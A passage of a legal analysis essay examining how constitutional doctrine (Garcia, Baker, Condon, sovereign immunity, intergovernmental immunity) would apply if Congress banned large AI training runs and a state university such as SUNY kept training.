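A bare majority decided Garcia, but later decisions supporting it were less close. South Carolina v. Baker (1988) concerned bearer bonds, which pay whoever holds the paper. No record shows who owns them, so they are convenient for tax evaders. In 1982 Congress removed the federal tax exemption for interest on most long-term state bonds unless the state registered their owners, and set similar rules for corporate and federal bonds. States could not realistically sell bonds without the exemption, so the Court treated the law as an outright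 ban on unregistered bonds.

South Carolina first argued that the political process had failed it because Congress had passed the law without enough information. Justice William Brennan rejected that argument, noting that the state had not even claimed that Congress had kept it from taking part or had singled it out and left it powerless. His reading made the exception in Garcia very narrow, and no state has since persuaded the Court that it applies.

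The National Governors' Association, which had joined the case, made a stronger argument. It said that Congress had commandeered state governments, because state officials had done a great deal of work to set up registration systems and legislatures had amended many statutes to permit them. Brennan answered that a state that wants to do something federal law regulates must often change its own rules first, which he called "a commonplace that presents no constitutional defect".

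New York v. United States invalidated a federal law that pushed states to legislate, but that law concerned private conduct. Congress wanted states to pass laws about waste that private companies had produced, or else to take ownership of it. In Baker, legislatures changed the rules for their own borrowing. A state could also avoid the bond rules by not issuing bonds of that kind, whereas it had no way to avoid the waste law.

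Suppose New York had passed a statute telling SUNY to train a public model using 2 × 10^25 operations, and Congress then banned training above 10^25. The Legislature would have to cancel the project or make it smaller. Under Baker that isn't commandeering, because New York would only be bringing its own project within the law. If Congress instead required the Legislature to pass a statute limiting what Columbia may train, it would be commandeering New York to regulate a private university.

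Baker also weakens any argument that university research is too central to state government for Congress to regulate. Borrowing is one of a state's most important powers, since it pays for schools, roads and prisons. If Congress can dictate the form of a state's bonds, the state will struggle to explain why its computers deserve more protection.

The facts of Reno v. Condon (2000) are even closer to computing. State motor vehicle departments hold drivers' names, addresses and photographs, and some states sold this information to businesses. Wisconsin earned about $8 million a year from the sales. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 restricted when states could disclose the records and when private buyers could pass them on. South Carolina, whose law allowed wider disclosure, sued. It argued that Congress was making state employees carry out a federal program, because they would have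 to spend time learning and applying the federal rules.

The Court ruled against the state unanimously, in an opinion by Rehnquist, by then chief justice. He accepted that the Act would take state employees time and effort, but Baker had held that this was not enough to make a law unconstitutional. The Act regulated states "as the owners of data bases" and did not make South Carolina pass laws for its citizens or help enforce federal rules against private people. Because the Act also covered private resellers, Rehnquist found that it applied generally, so he did not decide whether Congress could ever regulate states alone.

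In Murphy v. NCAA, a majority that included none of the justices who decided Garcia restated the rule that the ban on commandeering does not apply when Congress evenhandedly regulates an activity in which states and private parties both engage. The Court followed the same approach in Haaland v. Brackeen (2023). Some lawyers still want the Court to overrule Garcia, but the Court would then also have to explain what remained of Baker and Condon.

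### Empire AI Beta under the present rule

Together, these cases allow a federal law to bind a state under the following conditions:

1. Congress has power over the activity when private parties carry it on.
2. The statute makes clear that it covers states.
3. The state is carrying on the activity itself, rather than receiving an order to control what other people do.
4. Private parties who do the same thing have the same duty.
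5. Congress has not shut the state out of the political process or singled it out in a way that left it powerless.

Suppose the ban's threshold is 10^24 operations and a SUNY professor wants to use Beta for a run of 2 × 10^24, which would take the whole machine about 80 days. Because Empire AI is probably a private corporation, New York's strongest argument is that SUNY, as an arm of the state, is doing the training through its professor.

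This analysis assumes that Congress has power over private training, and clause A names states. It doesn't help New York that Beta serves researchers rather than customers, because California ran its railroad without profit and the schools in Wirtz were not businesses either. SUNY would be training the model itself, so the ban would regulate it as a developer. To comply, SUNY would have to tell the professor no and perhaps adopt a policy on large training runs, which is ordinary compliance under Baker and Condon.

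Equal treatment of public and private parties is unusually easy to prove for Beta. Most of Empire AI's members are private, and a Columbia professor who asked for the same 80 days on the machine would get the same answer as one at SUNY. New York's two senators and 26 House members could try to amend the bill. Losing that vote would not count as a failure of the political process, and the ban would still bind SUNY.

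A ban might also put a duty on whoever owns the computers, such as refusing any job above the threshold. That duty would probably be valid even if SUNY rented out time on its own cluster and its staff had to turn away a Columbia professor. Turning the professor away looks more like enforcing federal law against a private party, but Amazon and Microsoft would have to turn away their own customers in the same way. SUNY would have the duty because it owned a cluster, just as South Carolina had duties because it owned a database. Congress could not, however, tell SUNY's staff to stop Columbia from training on Columbia's own machines.

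## Objections a state could still raise to being bound

A state that wanted to keep training AI after Congress passed a ban would have four arguments left. It could argue that the ban's wording does not cover states, that the ban treats states worse than private developers, that it interferes with something essential to state government, or that the Supreme Court should overrule Garcia. The argument about wording has the best record in court, but Congress can defeat it by adding a line or two to the statute.

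### Whether "person" includes a state

The presumption that "person" leaves out governments rests partly on ordinary usage and partly on the Dictionary Act.

Ray Will ran into this presumption when he sued the Michigan state police, alleging that they had denied him a promotion to data systems analyst because they kept a political file on his brother, a former student activist. He sued under an 1871 civil rights law that allows suits against "every person" who violates someone's constitutional rights under state authority. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989), Justice Byron White wrote for five justices that a state was not a "person" under that law. White also relied on a clear-statement rule, under which Congress must make its intention to change the usual balance between the states and the federal government "unmistakably clear in the language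 of the statute".

In Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens (2000), a former lawyer for Vermont's environmental agency sued it under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the federal government's behalf. He accused the agency of overstating the hours its staff had worked on federally funded projects. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency was not a "person" he could sue under the Act. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that courts may set aside the presumption that "person" does not include a state only on "some affirmative showing of statutory intent to the contrary".

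Scalia found that the evidence weighed against reading "person" to include states. Congress had defined the word to include them in a neighboring section on demands for information, but not in the section on liability. The Act also tripled the damages, which made them punitive, and courts presume that Congress does not impose punitive damages on governments.

The presumption applies even when a government wants to count as a "person". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Postal Service had challenged a company's patent through a procedure open to any "person" other than the patent's owner. Six justices held that a federal agency could not use the procedure. Justice Sotomayor gave little weight to a Patent Office manual that had let agencies use a related procedure since 1981, and rejected the argument that including the government would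 serve the statute's broad purpose.

Federal lawyers would warn that exempting state clusters from a training ban could defeat the law, since a company might move its training to one. They may be right about the danger, but under Return Mail they would still need evidence in the statute's text or context that Congress meant to include states.

### "Person or entity" and the dispute over student jobs

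Sanders and Casar would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence. Federal lawyers would argue that "entity" is broader than "person" and that Congress must have added it for a reason. A state would answer that the word was added to cover trusts, partnerships and other private bodies. It would also point out that neither of the sponsors' penalties, prison and the "corporate death penalty", makes much sense for a state.

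Lawyers already dispute nearly the same words in immigration law. The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 makes it unlawful for "a person or other entity" to knowingly hire someone without federal work authorization. Arulanantham and Hairapetian (2024), in *State Employment Authorization*, argue that this does not stop the University of California from hiring undocumented students, because the prohibition does not mention states. Arulanantham, Motomura and Hairapetian (2022), in *Memo Analyzing Whether IRCA Applies to States*, contrast the prohibition with federal wage, family-leave and age-discrimination laws, which do name states. The Justice Department gave this reading some support in 1992, when it concluded that the same phrase elsewhere in the Act did not cover the federal government.

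Fishman's law journal article *California Dreamin'* (2025) responds to the professors. *Sorry, UC*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, an advocacy group, argues against their reading. It cites a Senate Judiciary Committee statement that the Act covers both public and private employers, and adds that exempting states, which employ more than five million people, would be inconsistent with the Act's objective. Neither point is strong after *Vermont Agency*, where Scalia gave no weight to a Senate committee's view of what "person" meant, and *Return Mail*, where Sotomayor held that a statute's general purpose was not enough.

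The phrase "person or other entity" has been in the immigration statute for 40 years, and no court has settled its effect on states. Two petitioners sued the university in 2024, and in 2025 a California appeals court ruled that its refusal to hire such students violated the state's own employment discrimination law. The state's high court declined to review that decision in October 2025, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court leaves untouched decision questioning UC policy* (2025). A sponsor who wants an AI ban to bind state universities would be unwise to rely on similar words.

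Who sues could also matter. In Vermont Agency a private person sued, and Scalia distinguished earlier cases in which the United States had sued a state. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, concurring, thought the Court had left open whether states are "persons" when the federal government sues under the same Act. In the State Belt Railroad case of 1936, the United States sued under a statute that covered any "common carrier". Justice Stone saw no reason to exempt a state's business from a law "all-embracing in scope and national in its purpose", which a state could obstruct as easily as an individual could.

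The Justice Department would surely quote that passage against SUNY. SUNY would probably win if the ban covered only a "person" and a private group sued. The case would be close if the ban covered any "person or entity" and the United States sued.

Even if SUNY won, its staff might still be at risk. A professor is a "person" under any definition, and in Hafer v. Melo (1991) the Court held that people could sue state officials personally under the civil rights law that did not reach Michigan. SUNY would argue that Congress cannot have meant to imprison employees for work their employer may lawfully do. That argument is reasonable, but the possible 20-year sentence would deter most researchers from relying on it.

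### The clear-statement rule in Gregory and Bond

A federal law that names states may still not cover all of their officials. Missouri's constitution made most judges retire at 70, and two judges sued under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Congress had expressly extended the Act to states in 1974, but it excluded elected officials and any "appointee on the policymaking level". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), Justice O'Connor found this an odd way to describe a judge. She still held that the Act did not protect the two men, because the phrase might include judges. The Act would cover judges only if it made their inclusion "plain to anyone reading the Act".

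O'Connor connected this rule to Garcia, in which she had dissented. She reasoned that if states must rely on Congress for protection, courts should be certain that Congress decided to intrude on them. Justice White, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that Missouri should win but objected to the rule. He thought it contradicted Garcia, in which the Court had told states to seek this protection from Congress rather than the courts.

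Bond v. United States (2014) extended the clarity requirement to a case in which no state was a party. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. Federal prosecutors charged her under a statute implementing a chemical weapons treaty. The statute forbade anyone to use a "chemical weapon" and defined the term to include almost any toxic chemical. Chief Justice John Roberts held that courts should not read such broad language to cover a purely local crime, which states normally handle, unless Congress clearly indicated that it should.

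How much Gregory and Bond would add to a state's case against a training ban is uncertain. Gregory concerned the choice of state judges, which is far closer to the core of state government than training a model, and Bond concerned a local assault, which is nothing like a training run of 10^25 operations. A court might well decide that AI research is not a sensitive enough area for the clear-statement rule to apply. The rule would help a state most if the ban contained a vague exemption. If Congress named states in the ban but exempted "government research facilities" without defining them, SUNY would claim the exemption and cite Gregory to argue that the ambiguity should be resolved in its favor.

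The table shows how the wording could change the result for four of the bodies that might do the training, assuming the United States is suing.

| Wording of the ban | SUNY | California's Government Operations Agency | Empire AI's corporation | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No person" | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably bound | Bound |
| "No person or entity" | Close | Close | Probably bound | Bound |
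| "No person, including a state or any of its agencies" | Almost certainly bound | Bound | Probably bound | Bound |

Empire AI's corporation is probably private for this purpose, and courts presume that "person" includes private corporations, so the wording makes little difference to it. Cities and counties would also have trouble arguing that "person" excludes them, since courts have long treated them as municipal corporations.

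Clause A of the example bill already names states, so a court would almost certainly reject the wording argument. Still, "any of its agencies" might leave room for the University of California to argue that its independence under the state constitution means it is not an agency. Listing public universities, political subdivisions and any other body that a state creates or controls would be safer. In Return Mail, Sotomayor quoted another useful phrase, "any governmental or nongovernmental entity", from a former patent statute. The Court had struck down that statute in 1999, but because of the states' immunity from private suits, not its wording.

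The definition should also apply to the entire Act. Clause E requires "owners of large computing clusters" to register but does not mention state owners. Under the reasoning in Vermont Agency, a state could argue that Congress named states in clause A and deliberately left them out of the registration duty. A federal AI department could not safely fix the omission later by regulation, because the clear-statement rule depends on the language of the statute.

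### A ban that treats states worse than companies

Even if a law clearly names states, a state could object that it singles them out. Garcia, Baker and Condon all concerned laws that also applied to private parties. South Carolina argued in Condon that Congress may regulate states only through such laws, and the Court left the question open.

A ban that covered only state-run clusters would force courts to decide whether Congress may regulate states without regulating private parties too. New York could make a strong case that it may not. In Garcia, the Court told states to look to Congress for protection, and that advice is more realistic when private companies share the burden. Amazon and Microsoft would lobby against a ban that covered everyone, but they would have much less reason to object to one that covered only SUNY and the University of Texas, and they might even welcome it. The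 Court's descriptions of its rule in the 1992 waste case and in Murphy also favor New York, since both refer to laws that treat states and private parties alike.

An older tax case supports the same idea. In New York v. United States (1946), which shares its name with the waste case, the Court upheld a federal tax on the state's sales of bottled mineral water from Saratoga Springs. Justice Felix Frankfurter emphasized that Congress was taxing mineral water no matter who sold it, and he distinguished this from a tax that only a state could owe.

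Congress would reply that the rule against commandeering concerns orders to govern other people. A law requiring SUNY to switch off its own machine does not make New York legislate or police anyone, even if no company has the same duty. Congress also often regulates one sector at a time. It protects the privacy of video rentals, credit reports and drivers' records through separate statutes, and it might regulate public and private computing in different laws. If the two laws were equally strict, it would be odd to strike one down just because Congress had passed them separately.

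But if Congress left private training alone, that reply would be much weaker. The state would have a better constitutional argument than any it could make against clause A, though the result will be uncertain until the Court decides the question Condon left open.

Other kinds of unequal treatment are less serious. A ban might exempt federal laboratories, such as the Energy Department's supercomputing centers. That would treat states worse than the federal government, but courts have compared states with private parties, and OpenAI would be at the same disadvantage. Congress can also control its own laboratories without a criminal statute. The exemption might produce strange results, though, because the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory under a federal contract. Its staff might be free to do a training run there that the law forbade a few hundred yards away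 on campus.

A licensing system is harder to judge. The Sanders–Casar bill would require a company to get a federal charter before building advanced AI. If universities could not apply, the law would exclude both SUNY and Columbia, so it would distinguish between universities and companies rather than between public and private bodies. SUNY would have a much stronger objection if Columbia could apply and it could not. Limiting charters to corporations might also cause trouble. SUNY is formally a corporation, but California's Government Operations Agency is not, so an apparently neutral rule would exclude some states because of how they organize themselves. Congress could avoid the problem by letting any state body apply on the same terms.

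Congress might also favor some states over others, for example by exempting clusters that were running before a certain date. Texas's Horizon might then qualify while New York's Gamma did not. In Shelby County v. Holder (2013), the Court relied on the "equal sovereignty" of the states when it struck down the formula that decided which states needed federal approval to change their voting laws. But that law applied to named places based on old data, and it concerned elections, which states largely run. A cutoff date that also applied to companies would be much easier to defend.

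### Functions that might be beyond Congress's reach

Garcia left a little room to argue that some state functions are immune. Justice Blackmun declined to say what limits the Constitution's structure might place on Congress, but he cited Coyle v. Smith (1911). Congress had admitted Oklahoma to the Union on condition that it keep its capital at Guthrie until 1913. Oklahoma moved the capital to Oklahoma City in 1910, and a Guthrie property owner sued. The Court sided with the state. Justice Horace Lurton wrote that choosing a seat of government, and spending state money on it, were "essentially and peculiarly state powers".

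Gregory suggests a similar limit. O'Connor described a state's choice of its judges as "a decision of the most fundamental sort for a sovereign entity". She wrote that the people's authority to set qualifications for their officials "may be inviolate" even against the commerce power, but said Garcia constrained the Court's ability to consider the question. She avoided the question by applying the clear-statement rule.

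So there is some support for protecting the decisions by which a state sets up its government. University research is very different from those decisions. Public universities are important to states, but federal law has governed their wages and imports for decades without changing who governs a state, and private universities do the same research. Arulanantham and Hairapetian, who advocate state autonomy, argue that a federal hiring ban would raise serious constitutional problems if it applied to high state officials, but they accept that it would not for many student jobs on campus.

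Coyle is also weaker support than it first appears. Lurton distinguished conditions on statehood from laws Congress could pass under its ordinary powers, such as the power over commerce. Congress had no general power to choose state capitals. A training ban would rest on a power that this analysis assumes Congress has, and it would apply to every state and company.

A state would have a somewhat stronger objection if the ban affected its own administrative use of AI. If a legislature wanted a model to draft bills, or a state supreme court wanted one to help with opinions, the state could argue that Congress was interfering with how its government makes decisions. But a ban on large training runs would take away only one tool, and the legislature and the court could still decide whatever they liked and use any model that was still legal. Federal law already affects how state offices operate,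 for instance through overtime rules for their staff.

The argument would be stronger against a federal law aimed at the decisions themselves, such as a law that forbade governors to take advice from an AI system or required state judges to use one. A broad ban on deploying certain systems would fall in between. If the ban applied equally to corporate boards and private law firms, a court would probably treat it as ordinary regulation of a dangerous product, though a state court's internal deliberations would be a poor test case for Congress.

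States could also try the exception that Baker recognized for extraordinary defects in the national political process, but it is hard to think of a realistic training ban that would qualify. A state might object that Congress passed the ban within days of an accident, with no hearings and little understanding of university computing, but South Carolina's similar complaint about the bond law failed in Baker. New York could hardly say that Congress had shut it out when its own senators and representatives had voted on the bill.

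### Whether Garcia will last

A state that lost on all these points could ask the Supreme Court to overrule Garcia. The Court has changed its mind on this subject twice, each time by five votes to four. It has also become willing to abandon much older precedents. In 2026, according to the National Governors Association's *2025-2026 U.S. Supreme Court Term*, it held in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, although it had upheld those limits in 1935.

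Some commentators want Garcia overruled. Law & Liberty's *Viva National League of Cities v. Usery*, written around 2017, calls Usery a "not-quite-dead decision" and urges conservatives to work with liberals to revive it, at a time when both had reasons to value state sovereignty. The campaign does not seem to have made much progress in court.

The current justices have written little about Garcia. In recent opinions they mostly rely on the narrower rule about evenhanded regulation, which Justice Samuel Alito stated for the majority in Murphy and Justice Amy Coney Barrett applied for seven justices in Brackeen. Justice Ginsburg's opinion for a unanimous Court in Mount Lemmon Fire District v. Guido (2018) applied the age discrimination law to even the smallest local governments, and no justice suggested that Congress lacked the power to regulate them.

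These opinions make it harder to argue that a majority is eager to bring back Usery, since Usery struck down a law that covered states along with everyone else. But they don't commit any justice to Garcia's theory that states should look to Congress for protection. A justice could reject that theory and still think that a law covering everyone may cover states.

Recent surveys of the Court's work show no sign of an imminent challenge to Garcia. Neither the governors' summary of the 2025–26 term nor Farnsworth's *Supreme Court Term Recap*, a brief for the National Federalism Commission, an interstate body, lists a case that reconsidered it. The cases Farnsworth previews for the next term concern other subjects. Farnsworth cites a recent Harvard Law Review article for the view that the Roberts Court does not appear to be pursuing a major rebalancing of federal and state power, but adds that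 several of its decisions have strengthened the states. The Court was still adding cases when the preview appeared, so the absence of a challenge is weak evidence about later terms.

A training ban would be an unusual case in which to challenge Garcia. Overruling it would put in doubt the overtime pay of state and local workers across the country, and the justices would have to consider that even in a case about one computer in Buffalo. New York would also need a replacement rule that protected the computer. Returning to Usery might not be enough, because training large models may not count as a traditional function of government.

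The Court could help states without overruling any precedent. It could require still clearer language from Congress, as it did in Gregory, or it could settle the question left open in Condon by forbidding laws that regulate only states. Neither change would defeat a well-drafted clause A. Because lower courts must follow Garcia until the Supreme Court overrules it, a state that challenged the ban on this ground should expect to lose at least twice before the justices decided whether to hear the case.

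## Enforcing the ban against a state that keeps training

Suppose clause A of the example bill binds New York, but SUNY starts a training run above the limit anyway. Under clause B, violators face federal inspection, injunctions, fines and prison. Most of these remedies would work against a state if the Justice Department brought the case, but private lawsuits would achieve much less.

### Why the Justice Department would have to sue

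Congress usually cannot remove a state's sovereign immunity from private suits, even in a law that clearly binds the state. In Seminole Tribe of Florida v. Florida (1996), the tribe sued Florida for refusing to negotiate in good faith over casinos. A federal gambling statute expressly allowed the suit, but the Supreme Court held, five to four, that Congress could not use its commerce powers to subject states to private suits in federal court.

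The decision ended a case that John Alden and other probation officers had brought against Maine for overtime pay under the federal wage law. They sued again in Maine's own courts. In Alden v. Maine (1999), the Supreme Court held, again by five votes to four, that Congress could not subject a state to such a suit in its own courts either.

Maine still had to obey the wage law. Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that the states had consented to suits by the United States when they ratified the Constitution, and the wage law already let the Secretary of Labor sue for unpaid wages and an equal amount in damages. He noted that the federal government, which had argued for the officers' right to sue, had not thought the matter worth "sending even a single attorney to Maine".

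The same division would apply to a training ban. If Congress let anyone harmed by an illegal run sue for damages, a court would dismiss a claim against SUNY but not one against Columbia. It would probably also hear a claim against Empire AI's corporation, which is unlikely to count as an arm of the state. The Justice Department could sue all three. Relying on federal lawyers seriously weakens the wage law, because states employ millions of people, but it would matter less for a training ban, because few state-run computers could reach the threshold.

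Congress might try to get around the rule by letting private people sue SUNY in the name of the United States, as they do under the False Claims Act. In Vermont Agency the Court said there was "a serious doubt" that the Constitution permits such suits against states, but it did not decide the question.

Supporters could also describe the ban as a defense measure. In Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety (2022), the Court let an Army reservist sue the Texas state police over his job, because the states had given up their immunity from suits under laws that Congress passes to build and maintain the armed forces. A limit on university research seems only distantly related to that purpose, though no court has considered the question.

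### Injunctions and contempt

Private parties have one established way around sovereign immunity, which is to sue an official instead of the state. In 1907 a federal court ordered Minnesota's attorney general, Edward Young, not to enforce the state's new railroad rates. The next day he went to a state court to enforce them, and the federal court held him in contempt. The Supreme Court upheld the contempt order in Ex parte Young (1908). It reasoned that an official who violates the Constitution is not acting for the state and so cannot share its immunity. This reasoning is something of a fiction, since in practice an order to the attorney general stops the state. Courts now apply the rule to violations of federal statutes as well.

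An Ex parte Young suit can stop a continuing violation but cannot make the state pay for a past one, so the timing of a suit over a training run matters. If an illegal run on Beta takes SUNY 80 days, a plaintiff who sues on day 20 could ask a court to order SUNY's chancellor to halt it. By day 90 there may be nothing left to stop, because clause A forbids training a model but not keeping one. A ban on possession, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, would make the violation last as long as SUNY kept the weights.

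A private plaintiff would face other obstacles. An advocacy group would struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require. A court might also conclude that Congress wanted only the federal government to enforce the ban. In Seminole Tribe the Court refused to allow an Ex parte Young suit against Florida's governor because Congress had provided a more limited remedy. An engineer whom SUNY fired for reporting the run would have a better case, if the ban protected whistleblowers. The engineer could probably get reinstatement but not back pay.

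The United States can seek an injunction against New York itself, so it does not need Ex parte Young. It would be sensible to also name the officials who control the machine, so that it is clear who must switch it off.

If state officials refused to obey the court's order, the court could hold them or the state in contempt. A court can also make the state pay for disobeying. In Hutto v. Finney (1978), a case about conditions in Arkansas prisons, Justice Stevens wrote that federal courts are not "reduced to issuing injunctions against state officers and hoping for compliance".

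Judges should normally try fining the government itself before punishing officials personally. Yonkers, New York, had agreed to a plan to desegregate its housing, but its council refused to pass the necessary law. A federal judge fined the city $100 on the first day, doubling the amount every day, and fined each council member who had voted no $500 a day. The council gave in as the city's fines approached $1 million a day. In Spallone v. United States (1990), the Supreme Court held that the judge should have waited to see whether the fines on the city worked before fining the members. That ruling depended partly on the members' role as legislators, so a chancellor or a data center manager could not expect as much patience from a judge.

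### Fines on a state treasury

Unlike a contempt fine, a fine for the violation itself applies even if the state stops training as soon as a court orders it to. The $100 penalty that California owed for a defective railroad coupler in 1936 is a direct precedent, but the amount was tiny and Congress had set it in advance. A modern penalty for training a dangerous model might run to tens of millions of dollars.

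The main difficulty is that courts presume statutes do not impose punitive damages on governments. Clause B applies to "violators", which must include a state that violates clause A, but New York would argue that the word is too vague to support a punitive fine. Congress could prevent this argument by adding "including a state" to clause B and setting a maximum fine.

The federal government should be able to collect a fine from a state. In West Virginia v. United States (1987), the Court required West Virginia to pay interest on a debt it owed the federal government for disaster relief. If a state legislature refused to appropriate money for a fine, the Treasury could try to deduct the amount from payments it owed the state.

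Courts have not tested whether the Constitution limits the size of a fine on a state. New York could cite Marshall's footnote in Fry. The footnote might help against a fine large enough to force hospitals to close, but not against one roughly equal to the cost of the training run.

### Prosecuting the people who run the machine

Clause B's criminal penalties would fall mainly on state employees, because only people can go to prison. Sovereign immunity does not protect them from federal prosecution. In Ex parte Virginia (1880), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a county judge for keeping Black citizens off juries, although choosing jurors was part of his job. That case involved the Fourteenth Amendment, which expressly limits states, but United States v. Gillock (1980) concerned ordinary federal crimes, including bribery. The Court refused to let a Tennessee state senator keep his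 legislative acts out of evidence, reasoning that enforcing federal criminal law outweighed respect for state government.

A state statute authorizing the work would be no defense. Marijuana cases show this most clearly, since many states license what federal law forbids. Oakland, California, made Ed Rosenthal an agent of the city so that he could grow marijuana for patients, but federal prosecutors still charged him. He cited a section of the federal drug law that protects local officers enforcing drug laws, but in 2006 a federal appeals court held that growing marijuana was not enforcement. The court ordered a new trial because of a juror's misconduct, and a second jury convicted him.

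SUNY's engineers would have less to rely on than Rosenthal, because the example bill contains no protection for state officers. They might argue that New York's attorney general had told them the run was legal. Federal courts sometimes accept this defense, but generally only when the bad advice came from a federal official.

The engineers' knowledge would matter more. A technician who replaces a failed chip may not know how large the run is, but the professor who planned it does. The example bill does not specify what a defendant must have known, and a real statute should. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, which covers reckless conduct, a manager who avoided asking about the size of a run might still be guilty.

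Prosecuting legislators for funding the machine would be much harder to defend. Gillock was accused of taking bribes, whereas a member of the Assembly who votes for a computing budget is doing nothing corrupt. Punishing the vote itself would also come close to commandeering the legislature. No court has decided such a case, and a sensible prosecutor would avoid bringing one.

No court has clearly settled whether the United States could indict New York itself. The federal government would have little reason to try, since a civil fine would cost the state just as much and require less proof.

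### What a corporate death penalty could mean

The summary by Sanders and Casar does not define the "corporate death penalty". The term could mean dissolving the organization, barring it from some line of business, or cutting it off from federal contracts and grants.

Congress could authorize a federal court to dissolve Empire AI's corporation for violating the ban, even though New York law created it and states normally decide when a corporation ends. The federal racketeering statute already allows courts to order "dissolution or reorganization". The federal court would have to issue the order itself, because a law requiring New York's officials to cancel the charter would be commandeering. If only one researcher had broken the rules, dissolution would also punish people who hadn't, since all ten member institutions would lose their shared computer. The members could presumably form another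 corporation unless the order prevented them.

SUNY is also formally a corporation, but dissolving it would close a large part of New York's government, including campuses and public hospitals. In Coyle, the Court protected a state's choices about how to organize its government, and a judge seems unlikely to read the words "corporate death penalty" as overriding them. Dissolving the University of California's corporation is even less plausible because it exists under the state constitution. California's Government Operations Agency has no charter to revoke.

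A narrower version could reach all of them. If a university broke the law, a court could bar it for ten years from running a large cluster, which would be much like an ordinary injunction. Cutting off all of the university's federal grants would be harsher and would resemble the spending condition in clause F. Courts have not tested any of these penalties against a state that trained an AI model. A drafter who wanted to reach states would do better to omit the phrase and list the remedies.

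### Refusing to help and obstructing

A state that has lost in court might stop training but still hinder federal inspectors. It can generally refuse to help them, but the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars it from regulating the federal government or discriminating against it. That doctrine dates to McCulloch v. Maryland (1819), in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's tax on a federal bank. Two disputes over immigration enforcement in 2026 show how courts have distinguished lawful refusals to help from violations of the doctrine.

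In February, Governor Mikie Sherrill ordered New Jersey's executive agencies not to let federal immigration officers enter nonpublic areas of state property for civil immigration enforcement or use state property as a base for it. Officers could still enter public areas, and could enter nonpublic areas with a warrant from a judge. The United States sued, and Judge Georgette Castner dismissed the case on September 4 (*United States of America v. The State of New Jersey*, 2026).

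The government argued that the order obstructed federal immigration law. Castner found nothing in that law requiring states to open their buildings. Congress had let immigration officers enter some private land near the border without a warrant, but had not mentioned state property. The government also cited a statute that makes it a crime to use force, intimidation or threats to prevent officers from doing their duties. Castner answered that New Jersey was only declining to contribute its own resources, and quoted an earlier ruling that "refusing to help is not the same as impeding".

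The government also invoked intergovernmental immunity. Castner held that New Jersey was acting as a proprietor deciding what could happen on its own property, rather than as a regulator. She took part of this reasoning from a case in which Texas had sued to stop federal agents from cutting its razor wire along the Mexican border, so states with very different politics have relied on this reasoning. She also found no discrimination against federal officers, because only the federal government enforces civil immigration law, so nobody else was in a comparable position.

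Owning the property does not settle every case, though. Castner distinguished a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision against King County, Washington, which had tried to stop private contractors from running deportation flights. The county owned the airport but used that ownership to control what other businesses did for the federal government. She also distinguished a Third Circuit decision blocking New Jersey's own ban on contracts for private immigration detention. A state that forbade local engineers to work for a federal AI inspectorate would have the same problem, especially if the inspectorate could not find engineers elsewhere.

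New York went further than New Jersey. In May, Hochul signed a law making it a crime for federal officers to wear masks on duty or fail to identify themselves. The penalty is up to 15 days in jail for a first offense and up to a year for later ones, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center's summary, *Cross-Litigation Over State of New York’s Sanctuary Law*. On August 3, Judge Mae D'Agostino temporarily blocked these rules, finding that they probably regulated federal officers directly (Vielkind 2026, *Federal judge blocks New York’s ban on ICE agents wearing masks*).

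New York had argued that its rule contradicted no federal law because none required masks. That would be a reasonable answer to a preemption claim, but intergovernmental immunity does not depend on a conflicting federal statute. The Ninth Circuit had taken the same view in April when it blocked a California law requiring federal officers to display identification. According to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court blocks California law barring immigration officers from wearing masks* (2026), the court held that a state law directly regulating the United States is void even if the regulated activity is not essential to federal operations.

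D'Agostino had criticized masked agents at a hearing in July. She let stand another part of the New York law, which ends agreements for local police to help enforce immigration law. The state could withdraw its own officers from federal work but could not threaten federal officers with jail.

Trial judges made these decisions, and appeals courts may change the rules. *United States v. New Jersey* (Krumins and Abufarha, 2026) lists no appeal from Castner's decision as of September 26, though the government had until early November to file one. Hochul and Attorney General Letitia James said in August that they were considering their options on masks, and no appeal seems to have been publicly reported since.

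A related appeal could matter more. Castner relied heavily on D'Agostino's *Memorandum-Decision and Order* (2025), which dismissed a federal challenge to New York's limits on immigration arrests in state buildings and around courthouses. The federal government appealed to the Second Circuit in January 2026, according to ILRC's *Suit Against New York Over Executive Orders and Courthouse Arrests Law*. If that court rejects the distinction between proprietor and regulator, Castner's decision will lose much of its support, and New York will have less control over who enters its data centers. The government has also appealed the dismissal of a suit against four New Jersey cities, News From The States reports, but that case may be decided on whether the government could sue at all.

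### Federal inspectors at the door

Suppose federal inspectors arrive at a SUNY-owned data center and ask to see the machines. SUNY's staff refuse to let them in, citing the New Jersey decision.

If SUNY is training the model, that decision doesn't help it much. The officers in that case wanted to use New Jersey's property to enforce immigration law against other people, and that law did not regulate the state as an owner of buildings. Here the inspectors want to find out whether SUNY itself is breaking the ban. A private company would have to submit to the same inspection, so the duty is part of the generally applicable law that binds SUNY under Garcia and Condon. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission already inspects research reactors at public universities on much the same basis.

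The inspectors should still bring a warrant. In Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc. (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors generally need one when a business refuses to let them in. A reasonable inspection plan is enough to get the warrant, so inspectors do not have to show that the business has probably broken the law. It is unclear whether a state has the same Fourth Amendment protection as a business, but a warrant would avoid the question.

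The state has a better argument if it only owns the building and a private tenant is training the model. SUNY's position is then closer to New Jersey's, and it could probably keep inspectors out of its nonpublic areas unless they had a warrant or a clear right of entry. Congress could require everyone who rents space to a large cluster, public or private, to admit inspectors, and SUNY would then have that duty as a landlord. Some of Castner's reasoning suggests that forcing a state to open its property for enforcement against others would be commandeering, but she was considering a federal policy aimed at state cooperation, not a rule for all landlords. The federal government can also take state land for public use if it pays compensation, so it is hard to argue that a right to enter is always beyond its power.

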